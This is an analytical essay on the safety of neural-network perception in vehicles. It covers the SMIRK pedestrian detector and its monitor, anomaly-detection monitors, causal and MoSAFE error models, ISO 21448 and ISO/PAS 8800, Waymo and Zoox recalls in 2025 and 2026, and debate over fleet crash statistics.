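| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
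|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but for the last row they compare the result with a limit of 3%. The requirement is that 99% of sequences have no more than one miss in five images, which allows only 1% to have more, and SMIRK with its monitor fails to meet it.

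The last row also shows that misses cluster. With the monitor, SMIRK missed the pedestrian in about 2% of the images that showed one within 80 metres. If these misses were independent, about 0.4% of five-image sequences would contain two or more, a sixth of the actual figure.

The monitor reduced false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Each figure appears in about 67,500 verification images, and the results for each figure show where most of the extra misses came from.

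| Person | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Male construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |

Borg and colleagues identify children as the hardest group for SMIRK to detect, but nearly all the children it missed were more than 80 metres away, where the requirements do not apply. Within 50 metres, it missed only 0.81% of children.

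The construction worker seems the more serious case. He accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 misses that the monitor added, and all of those were within 50 metres. By a rough calculation from the published counts, SMIRK missed him in about 9% of the images at that range. The 7% limit applies to all pedestrians together, so SMIRK passes with 3.2% overall, although it would fail on this figure alone. People in work clothes are also among those most likely to be standing on a country road.

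Partly visible people were difficult too. Of the pedestrians at the edge of the image, the detector found 84%, or 78% with the monitor.

### Driving tests, and the limits of the case

The project also tested the whole system in the simulator. Combining the settings for speed, distance, angle and so on gives 2,430 possible pedestrian scenarios. The engineers selected 25 that together include every pair of settings. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. In 13 further scenarios with simple shapes, SMIRK never braked. It passed repetitions of all 38 scenarios with slightly altered numbers.

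The construction worker appeared in four of the 25 scenarios, and SMIRK braked for him each time, so the driving tests did not reveal the monitor's problem with him. Even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample, 25 successes would show with 95% confidence only that SMIRK fails to brake in less than about 11% of cases.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically examine how the safety case would carry over to a real car, or how it would change if SMIRK shared a car with other driver-assistance systems. They also note that all pedestrians had the same radar signature and all shapes had another, simpler one, so more realistic signatures might have changed the results. In earlier work, they found that similar tests in two simulators can give considerably different results. They say nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

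Its greatest merit is that the data are public. An outsider can find the construction worker in the tables, but could not in a summary saying that the detector had met its targets.

### Detection and false alarms in other monitors

Many monitors use the detector's or classifier's own output instead of a separate network. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, compared three methods of this kind on four image classifiers. The simplest, known as the baseline, gives each image an anomaly score of

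1 − (highest class probability).

If a network gives its most likely class a probability of 0.97, the score is 0.03 and the image probably passes. ODIN, another of the methods, first changes the image slightly in a way that tends to affect familiar and unfamiliar images differently.

The networks had learned to classify small photographs into ten classes. The test also included photographs of other things, pictures of house numbers, and random noise. The table shows how many *familiar* images each monitor rejected when its threshold was strict enough to reject 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

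| Unfamiliar images | DenseNet-121, baseline | DenseNet-121, ODIN | VGG16, baseline | VGG16, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other photographs | 57% | 56% | 60% | 61% |
| House numbers | 13% | 10% | 31% | 45% |
| Random noise | 3% | 8% | 98% | 100% |

A monitor that rejects more than half of familiar images is useless in a car. Results were worst when the unfamiliar images most resembled ordinary photographs, except that VGG16 failed almost completely on noise. It assigned higher confidence to noise than to most real pictures, although a person would consider noise the easiest case.

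Henriksson and colleagues also found that monitoring generally improved as the underlying network became more accurate. A carmaker therefore has to test its monitor again after retraining the detector, even if the monitor itself is unchanged. The exact rates should not be applied to cars, because the pictures were tiny and showed one object each, and the researchers did not tune the methods separately for each network.

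Because SMIRK's rule makes every rejection permanent, false alarms also add up over an encounter. If a monitor wrongly rejects 1% of images, and the errors are independent, it has an 18% chance of rejecting a pedestrian at least once in 20 images. Real errors cluster, so the chance would usually be lower, but the rule still makes a small error rate per image much more dangerous.

A car's response to a rejection matters as much as the error rate. SMIRK does not brake after a rejection, on the assumption that other systems in the car handle animals and other obstacles. A driverless car could instead treat an unfamiliar object as an obstacle and slow down. A false alarm would then cause unneeded braking rather than a missed pedestrian.

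### Tracing one error to its source

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) extends the cause-and-effect model of ISO 21448 at both ends. It traces unsafe behaviour back to its origin in development, a shortcoming in the training data or the network's design that left the network with an insufficiency. It also includes the later processing that should have caught the wrong output.

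Applied to the construction worker, the chain could look like this:

| Link in the chain | Construction worker |
|---|---|
| Cause in development | Training images of three people, none in work clothes |
| Insufficiency | The autoencoder rebuilds his appearance badly |
| Triggering input | The worker within 50 metres, in certain views |
| Wrong output | The monitor classifies him as unfamiliar |
| Missing safeguard | No later step can overrule the monitor |
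| Unsafe action | The car does not brake |

Burton's diagram places a monitor in the later processing that catches errors. Here the detector had usually recognised the worker, and the monitor turned a correct result into a wrong one. Engineers therefore need to analyse a learned monitor as a possible source of errors.

The published counts show that the detector gave wrong outputs, but the training data is only a likely cause. Engineers could test this explanation by adding a figure in work clothes to the training images and repeating the verification with a different worker. If the detector still missed the worker, the cause would have to be something else, such as the worker's posture or outline.

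Burton also recommends writing the requirement as a contract. Whenever the situation satisfies certain assumptions *A*, the output has to satisfy a guarantee *G*. Since no network does this every time, the system is acceptable if

Pr(*G* | *A*) ≥ *AC*,

where *AC* is the acceptance criterion. The probability depends on how often each situation occurs on the road, which nobody knows exactly, so any measured rate is an approximation. Burton therefore wants additional evidence about a network's weaknesses and about how well the safeguards catch its errors.

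A single probability can also hide poor performance on particular types of input, such as the construction worker. Burton mentions guarantees that would help, including an equal distribution of errors across types of input and a limit on successive errors. Engineers could equalize errors by making the detector worse for everyone, so they would also need to set a minimum level of performance for each group.

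### How many missed images are too many

Czarnecki and Kuwajima's hazardous error patterns show how long an error has to last before someone gets hurt, which a chain of causes does not. They belong to a model called STEAM, and a method called MoSAFE derives them by working backwards from a collision.

In the main example, a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 metres per second. It plans to brake gently, at 1 m/s², and stop 5 metres behind the vehicle after 15 seconds. If the detector misses the vehicle for a while, the car stops braking and accelerates at 1 m/s². When the detector finds the vehicle again, the car can brake at up to 8 m/s².

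A short interruption is most dangerous near the end. Suppose the car has slowed to 2.5 metres per second and is 8.2 metres from the vehicle. If it accelerates for 1.97 seconds, it covers 6.9 metres and reaches 4.5 metres per second. That leaves 1.3 metres, and the stopping distance is about the same, 4.5² / (2 × 8). The car just touches the vehicle, whereas an interruption of the same length at any other time would do less harm.

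The longer braking is interrupted, the faster a collision can be. Czarnecki and Kuwajima add up the time without braking and use ISO 26262's severity classes to calculate the worst outcome that could result.

| Total time without braking | Highest impact speed | Highest severity |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | No collision | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1 |
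| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| Over 3.57 s | 15 m/s | S3 |

They then trace the interruption back through the software. The car stops braking when its tracker, which follows objects from image to image, no longer reports the vehicle. The tracker bridges short gaps, so it can reduce misses but never add any. At ten images a second, missed detections therefore cannot cause a collision unless the detector misses the vehicle in at least 19 of 150 images. Because people wrote the tracker and the braking rule, engineers can analyse them exactly, but they have to estimate from test data how often the detector produces such a pattern of misses.

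Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked the method on a complete driving system in a detailed simulator, with different speeds and delays. Their calculation predicted that up to 16 misses in a row would be safe. In the simulation, 23 misses caused no collisions in 100 runs, 24 caused collisions in 17% of runs, and 27 caused collisions in every run. The calculation was conservative, mainly because the real software accelerated less than the model assumed. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one scenario, and the researchers had adjusted the model's parameters to the same simulator.

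The same reasoning applies to SMIRK's permanent rejections. At 70 km/h, or 19.4 metres per second, a standing pedestrian is 78 metres away when the time to collision reaches four seconds. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² needs about 24 metres to stop, so it can travel another 54 metres before it must brake. That takes 2.8 seconds, or about 28 images at ten a second. A single wrong rejection would be harmless if the monitor could reverse it, but because it cannot, an early one has the same effect as missing the pedestrian in every image that follows.

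MoSAFE also departs from ISO 21448 on triggering conditions. Czarnecki and Kuwajima doubt that engineers can always identify these conditions, since image noise or a background that nobody can describe in words may make a detector miss an object. They consider it enough to divide the driving conditions into classes and measure the rate of dangerous error patterns in each. This is more practical, but it works only if the classes separate the cases that matter. A division by age and distance would not have isolated the construction worker. Knowing the cause also helps engineers decide which images to collect, so it seems sensible to look for triggering conditions when a class has a poor result.

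### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO 21448 does not explain in detail how to develop a network or judge its training data. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, from 2024, gives guidance on both. It extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to cover their insufficiencies. According to Henriksson and colleagues, ISO has to turn this publicly available specification into a full standard within six years or withdraw it.

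Its approach has three main elements. Engineers derive *AI safety requirements* from the requirements for the vehicle, as the SMIRK project did when it split "if and only if" into a limit on missed pedestrians and one on false detections. They analyse the *dataset* for gaps and errors that could make the car unsafe. SMIRK's engineers, for example, could have asked what happens when the car meets somebody dressed unlike the three people in the training images. Finally, they write an *assurance argument* that connects the requirements to the evidence. Czarnecki and Kuwajima see the document as the place for guidance on meeting limits such as those from MoSAFE.

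Other documents cover neighbouring ground. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, deals with AI and functional safety in all industries. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: engineers can apply existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify other methods that provide the necessary properties.
- Class III: no such set of methods is available.

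The report also distinguishes *usage levels*. At level A, the AI is part of a safety function, while at level B engineers use it only to develop one. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and at level D it is separated enough to have no influence on it. SMIRK's detector is clearly at level A. Its class is harder to decide because it depends on whether tests and monitors provide enough assurance. The scheme does not settle that question, but it helps people state where they disagree. Someone who accepts the safety case would say class II, and a sceptic might say class III.

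ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, covers the design and testing of complete automated driving systems at levels 3 and 4. It would not apply to SMIRK, which only assists a driver. ISO is working on a third edition of ISO 26262. Until it appears, carmakers have to combine the 2018 edition with ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800.

### Can a QM component be dangerous?

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, a February 2026 paper by engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, warns against concluding that a component cannot cause a SOTIF hazard if it is rated QM, which means that only ordinary quality processes apply to it.

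The paper's example is a level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable motorways. A perception function checks whether the road qualifies, for instance by judging the lane markings. If it wrongly accepts a road, the driver may let go of the wheel where they still need to steer. The engineers rated this unintended activation QM because the driver remains responsible. Their SOTIF analysis gave it severity S2 and controllability C2, so the hazard needs further analysis under ISO 21448.

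The general claim is right, because the two standards treat exposure differently. ISO 26262 can rate a severe hazard QM if the driving situation is rare, whereas ISO 21448 requires engineers to look for causes even then. ISO 26262's table has 36 combinations of severity, exposure and controllability above class 0. Half of them lead to QM, and ISO 21448 would still require engineers to analyze each of those.

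The example is less convincing. With S2 and C2, the rating is QM only if exposure is E1 or E2. It rises to ASIL A at E3 and ASIL B at E4. The driver's responsibility cannot justify QM by itself, because the controllability class already accounts for the driver. The engineers also assume, for the sake of discussion, that the remaining risk is too high. They therefore describe how a QM component could cause an unacceptable hazard but do not show that one has, and they give no evidence of how many companies make the mistake.

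If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, that person could die, so severity is S3. An attentive driver can usually brake, so an analyst might choose C1 for controllability, and exposure might be E2 on an empty country road. The sum is 6, which gives QM. Yet few people would accept that a pedestrian brake's detector needs no safety analysis. The rating is defensible for a malfunction that leaves the driver no worse off than in a car without the system. It is harder to defend if drivers come to rely on the brake and pay less attention.

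A practical remedy is to keep the QM rating for malfunctions but record the SOTIF result beside it. For the hands-off system, the Qualcomm engineers recommend checking the road with different kinds of sensing and setting strict conditions for activation. This would make the system unavailable on some suitable roads, which seems reasonable when the alternative is a driver letting go of the wheel at the wrong time.

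### Driving models without an object list

Every method so far relies on a detector whose output engineers can compare with what was there. An *end-to-end* driving model, which Salay and colleagues advised against, may plan a path or issue steering and braking commands without producing a list of objects to check.

If an end-to-end car brakes for a road sign, engineers have no object label to check, but they can define misidentification as responding to the sign as the car would to a vehicle in the same place. To test for this, they could simulate the road with the sign, with a vehicle instead, and with neither. If the car brakes in the first two simulations but not the third, the sign caused the braking in the first. They still would not know whether the network had confused the sign with a vehicle or had learned to slow down near such signs for another reason, perhaps because human drivers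 in the training data did so.

Such comparisons require images that differ only in the sign. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that producing these images may be infeasible for some conditions. Simulators that rebuild scenes from real recordings may make this easier, but engineers then have to show that the network responds to the rebuilt scene as it would to the original.

MoSAFE's limit of 1.97 seconds without braking describes the car's behaviour, so it applies whatever software the car runs. But engineers can no longer translate it into a limit on the images a detector may miss and test that on thousands of labelled pictures. They have to run the whole model in simulation, where each action changes what the cameras record next.

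A driving plan is also harder to judge than a detection. Engineers can check a box around a pedestrian against the pedestrian's true position, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that there is no ground truth for a driving plan. One careful driver may slow down for a child at the kerb and another may move over. Engineers therefore have to define which actions are unsafe, so they face the problem of specification again in a different form.

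Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe three kinds of automated search for systems that engineers can test only from the outside. One looks for any situation that makes the car behave dangerously, another for the most likely such situation, and a third estimates the overall probability of dangerous behaviour. Only the third gives a figure that engineers can compare with an acceptance criterion. All three may still miss that a car brakes for one particular sign in low sun if the simulator does not reproduce the glare correctly.

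A system without a detector can also be harder to monitor. SMIRK's monitor worked on single objects only after the engineers cropped the image to the detector's bounding box. Without a detector there is no such box, and a monitor that examines the whole image may detect fog but miss an unfamiliar object on the road.

Developers can train an end-to-end model to produce an object list as an additional output. Engineers can test and record this list, but it may not match what determines the driving. For example, the model might correctly list a sign and still brake for it unnecessarily. Engineers would have to show that the list and the driving are connected, for instance by changing the model's internal representation of an object and checking that both the list and the planned path change accordingly.

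Another option is to keep a separate emergency brake with its own detector alongside the end-to-end model. Engineers could then assess that detector with the methods used for SMIRK. The emergency brake would brake for some obstacles the model missed, but it could not prevent the model from braking for a sign unless the developers also let it overrule the model's requests to brake. It could then cancel braking for a real vehicle that its own detector had missed.

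## Recognition errors in driverless fleets, 2025 and 2026

A driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat to brake when the software misreads the road. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Amazon's Zoox run driverless taxis in American cities. In 2025 and 2026, both companies had to recall their taxis because the cars had misread or mishandled some situations.

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a report with NHTSA describing the defect, the events that led to the recall and the remedy. Waymo and Zoox own all their driverless cars, so they usually carry out a recall by installing new software or limiting where the cars drive. The number of recalled vehicles includes every car that had the software, whether or not it went wrong. Both companies put the share of vehicles with the defect at 100%, as expected when every car runs the same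 program.

| Recall | Vehicles | Reported events | Interim restriction | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, May 2025: chains and gates | 1,212 | 16 collisions | None reported | New software, installed by December 2024 |
| Waymo, April 2026: flooded roads | 3,791 | 1 | No driving at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads | Still in development in May 2026 |
| Waymo, June 2026: freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 entries | Limits on freeway driving | New software, installed in June 2026 |
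| Zoox, July 2026: heavy smoke | 105 | 1 | Stricter measures to keep away from active fires | New software, installed in July 2026 |

NHTSA's form has a field for the cause of the defect. The companies gave no cause there in any of these four recalls, so outsiders have to infer the cause from the descriptions of the defect and the events.

### Chains and gates

In May 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into collisions between Waymo cars and stationary objects. It cited seven collisions with chains or gates since December 2022, and Waymo later reported nine more. Nobody was injured. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded.

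A detector may miss a chain across a driveway because the chain is thin. It may also report the chain correctly, and the planning software may then treat the chain as something harmless, such as a twig. Better training images would help only with missed detections, and it is unclear from Waymo's description how many of the 16 collisions involved one.

Waymo had installed the new software in every car by 26 December 2024, more than four months before it filed the recall. It states that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions but gives no figure.

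### Water that the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected "potentially untraversable" water, slowed down and drove on. The Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* links the recall to severe weather in San Antonio, Texas.

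A missed detection therefore cannot explain what happened. The public record is consistent with two other explanations. The software may have lacked a rule to stop for water of uncertain depth, which would be an insufficiency of specification, or it may have had such a rule but estimated that the water was too shallow for it to apply, which would be a performance insufficiency.

The word "potentially" suggests that the system's classification was uncertain, so the response should depend on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose driving into deep water is 50 times as bad as stopping for a shallow puddle. As with a detector's threshold, the car should then stop whenever the chance of deep water is at least 1 / (1 + 50), or about 2%. A car that drives on whenever the water is "probably" shallow uses far too high a threshold. But stopping in a lane of a fast road is also dangerous, so the right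 ratio may be lower than 50.

On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that might flood. This narrowed the operational design domain but did not make the cars better at handling water. NHTSA then asked Waymo to describe a permanent remedy, which it had not yet done.

The April restriction may not have been enough. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, some of which may have been slower streets that the restriction did not cover.

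### Closed freeway lanes and wrong priorities

The June recall covers two groups of events. In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a freeway lane.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo states that the Phoenix cars did not recognise the signs. It says the Bay Area cars put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

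A car can drive through cones that it has detected correctly. Planning software commonly gives each possible path a penalty and chooses the path with the lowest one. If staying close to a swerving lorry has a penalty of 5 and crossing a line of cones has a penalty of 3 (invented numbers), the car crosses the cones. If the detector had missed the cones, crossing them would have had no penalty and the car would have taken the same path. A bystander could not tell the two cases apart, but engineers can if they have a recording of what the detector reported. Waymo has not said how many of the seven cars belonged to each case.

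The remedy addresses both causes. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight against other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and let remote staff do more to help a car that has entered one. Knowing about planned closures seems especially valuable because it does not depend on the car recognising a sign. Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving from 25 June.

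### Smoke at a fire scene

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox car came to a fire where heavy smoke hid the emergency scene and nobody had yet put out cones. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker then guided it as it reversed out.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox describes software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". This is the clearest recognition error of the four recalls, although Zoox also mentions detection and response together. Smoke is difficult because a vehicle must avoid both the smoke and what it hides, such as firefighters.

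Zoox searched its records for similar events and found none. This is weak evidence that the problem is rare, because only 105 vehicles were running the software, which was first released in April. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) also quotes the top US auto safety official, who had warned a week earlier of a wider problem, a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders.

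### California's freeway ban and two further recalls

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. It made the order public on 17 November. KPBS's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) describes the two incidents that led to it. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

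The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" to the public. It noted that the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar incidents in May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in other states, but it still drives on ordinary streets and tests on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

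Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, separate from the June filing, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One again concerns closed freeway lanes, but covers later events and more vehicles. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reports a fleet of 4,488 vehicles and eight events between 1 October and 6 November, with three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It has no permanent remedy yet, so the cars are staying off freeways.

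The last three events are the most telling because they happened after Waymo updated its software, on 6 November, to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that three days after the update, three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. Wilkins also quotes a description of the cars as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He credits it to the DMV, but his link leads to the recall notice. The wording again covers both recognition and response.

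The June remedy was evidently incomplete, but it may still have helped. Suppose the cars entered one closed lane in 100 before the update and one in 1,000 after it, but met ten times as many closures because the service had grown. The number of incidents would be the same. Outsiders cannot judge the remedy from the recall figures, which do not include how many closed lanes the cars passed correctly.

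### Losing what the car had already recognised

The other November recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but when something briefly hid the officer from view, the car drove on and collided with another vehicle. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), from the car news site AutoSpies, dates the crash to 8 May 2026. It adds that passing traffic had blocked the view and that the other vehicle came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished installing an update on 6 November.

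The detector may have worked correctly throughout, since no officer was visible when the car moved off. A test that compares its output with each image would not reveal the problem. The car needed a rule that an instruction to stop remains valid until somebody withdraws it. Engineers can write such a rule in conventional software, but they must also decide what the car should do if the officer leaves without waving it on.

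Uber's car in Tempe, which discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions, had a related weakness. Zoox reported another case in May 2025, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). A Zoox car that had stopped, or was moving at less than 0.5 metres per second, might in rare cases set off without continuing to detect a person lying right beside it, even though it may have detected the same person seconds before.

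Waymo had similar trouble with school buses. American drivers generally have to wait while a stopped school bus flashes its red lights. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers Waymo cars that stopped or were stopping for a bus and then moved off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The cars had evidently responded to the bus at first, but then may have lost track of the lights or followed a rule that let them go too early.

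### Monitoring in service

ISO 21448 requires carmakers to monitor a system after its release, and these recalls give some idea of how well that works. Waymo can react quickly. Its safety committee met the day after five cars entered the Phoenix construction zones, and it restricted freeway driving.

However, a company first has to find out that something has gone wrong. A collision shows clearly in a car's data, but driving through a closed lane without hitting anything may not, because a car that fails to recognise a construction zone would not normally record that it is in one. The company then depends on passengers, police and road workers to report the event. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, a passenger recalls that his robotaxi sped up in a construction zone in May with police behind it. Once engineers know of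 one such event, they can search recordings from the whole fleet for others, as Zoox did after the fire.

Monitoring also has to continue after the repair. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's school-bus update had failed. The inquiry covers nearly 3,000 cars, and most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update. A second NHTSA inquiry and one by the NTSB concern a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January. Neither agency has yet publicly established whether recognition played a part.

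NHTSA has also been investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that needs an attentive driver, performs in poor visibility. It opened the inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In March 2026, it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall. The main issue is whether the system detects when its camera images are too poor to rely on and warns the driver in time.

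### Crash rates over 170 million miles

Waymo's overall crash record looks much better than its list of recalls. The company compares its crashes per mile with an estimated rate for human drivers in the areas where it operates, and by 2026 the comparison covered more than 170 million driverless miles (270 million kilometres). In its latest figures, Waymo claimed 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that injure someone (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). A year earlier, it claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, 2025).

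Serious crashes are rare, so the exact percentage is less certain than it looks. Suppose human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes over the same distance and Waymo had two, a reduction of 95%. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 99%, which would still be a large advantage. The evidence on deaths is much thinner. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

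Waymo has an interest in the result, and it chooses where its cars drive. The human rate is also an estimate, because many minor crashes are never reported to the police. In *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), the Los Angeles Times analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though the number of accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew. This supports the trend but does not test the comparison with human drivers.

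Outside experts mostly accept that driverless cars have a good average safety record, but they still have concerns. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco says the data show that automated vehicles remain safer than human drivers, but that they often cannot understand context. Philip Koopman, professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed the freeway restrictions and called the incidents "concerning". Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the NTSB, wants driverless cars to meet a higher standard than human drivers.

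### A low average and a repeated failure

A driverless fleet can have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still handle one situation much worse. Suppose that over 100 million miles human drivers would have 300 injury crashes and the fleet has 60. Each group encounters 1,000 closed freeway lanes. The human drivers enter one and the fleet enters 20, and one entry in 100 injures somebody.

| | Human drivers | Driverless fleet |
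|---|---|---|
| Closed lanes entered | 1 | 20 |
| Expected injury crashes in closed lanes | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Injury crashes everywhere else | 300 | 60 |

The fleet is 20 times worse at closed lanes, but its overall injury rate is still 80% lower. The problem does not show up in that rate because closed lanes are rare and entering one seldom injures anyone.

The two kinds of driver also fail for different reasons. People crash because they are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, problems that software does not have. But people rarely mistake a row of cones for an open lane, while a fleet whose cars share the same software can make that mistake repeatedly. All 13 entries in the June recall happened on three days, seven of them on 18 May. Human errors are more scattered, because one driver's mistake does not make the next driver more likely to repeat it.

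An average also mainly reflects the roads where most of the miles were driven. Waymo opened freeway rides only in 2025, in five areas, so its record probably reflects mainly city streets. That record offers little reassurance to people who repair freeways at night, who bear the risk of a closed-lane error even if they have never taken a robotaxi.

### The case for a broader definition of safety

Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that the usual definitions of safety are too narrow for cars without drivers. Safety standards focus on reducing risk from hazards engineers have identified, and they were developed for vehicles with a human in charge. Besides steering, drivers noticed things nobody had planned for, decided when conditions were too bad to continue, dealt with other people on the road and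 answered to the law, and without a driver the system has to do all of this.

Koopman and Widen therefore propose to call a system safe only if it meets all of its safety constraints, which can include legal and ethical requirements as well as limits on total risk. They also extend risk to include patterns of losses as well as single losses. On this view, a fleet that repeatedly drives into construction zones may be unsafe even if its injury rate is very low, and saving lives elsewhere does not cancel the risk it imposes on road workers.

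One reply is that ISO's definition of unreasonable risk already allows for this, because it is based on society's moral standards and does not require an average. NHTSA and Waymo treated entries into closed lanes as a safety defect although nobody had been hurt. A broader definition could also make safety harder to measure, since engineers can count injuries but may disagree about which ethical constraints apply.

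A more serious worry is that applying such constraints too rigidly can cause harm. In the example above, taking the whole fleet off the road until it handled closed lanes properly would prevent 0.2 injury crashes per 100 million miles, but it would cause about 240 more if human drivers took over those trips.

This is a strong argument against grounding a fleet over one weakness, but not against restricting it where it is weak. California barred Waymo from freeways but let it continue on city streets, where it probably earned most of its good record. Koopman and Widen's definition helps justify such an order because it gives a regulator grounds to act on a pattern of near misses before a road worker is killed.
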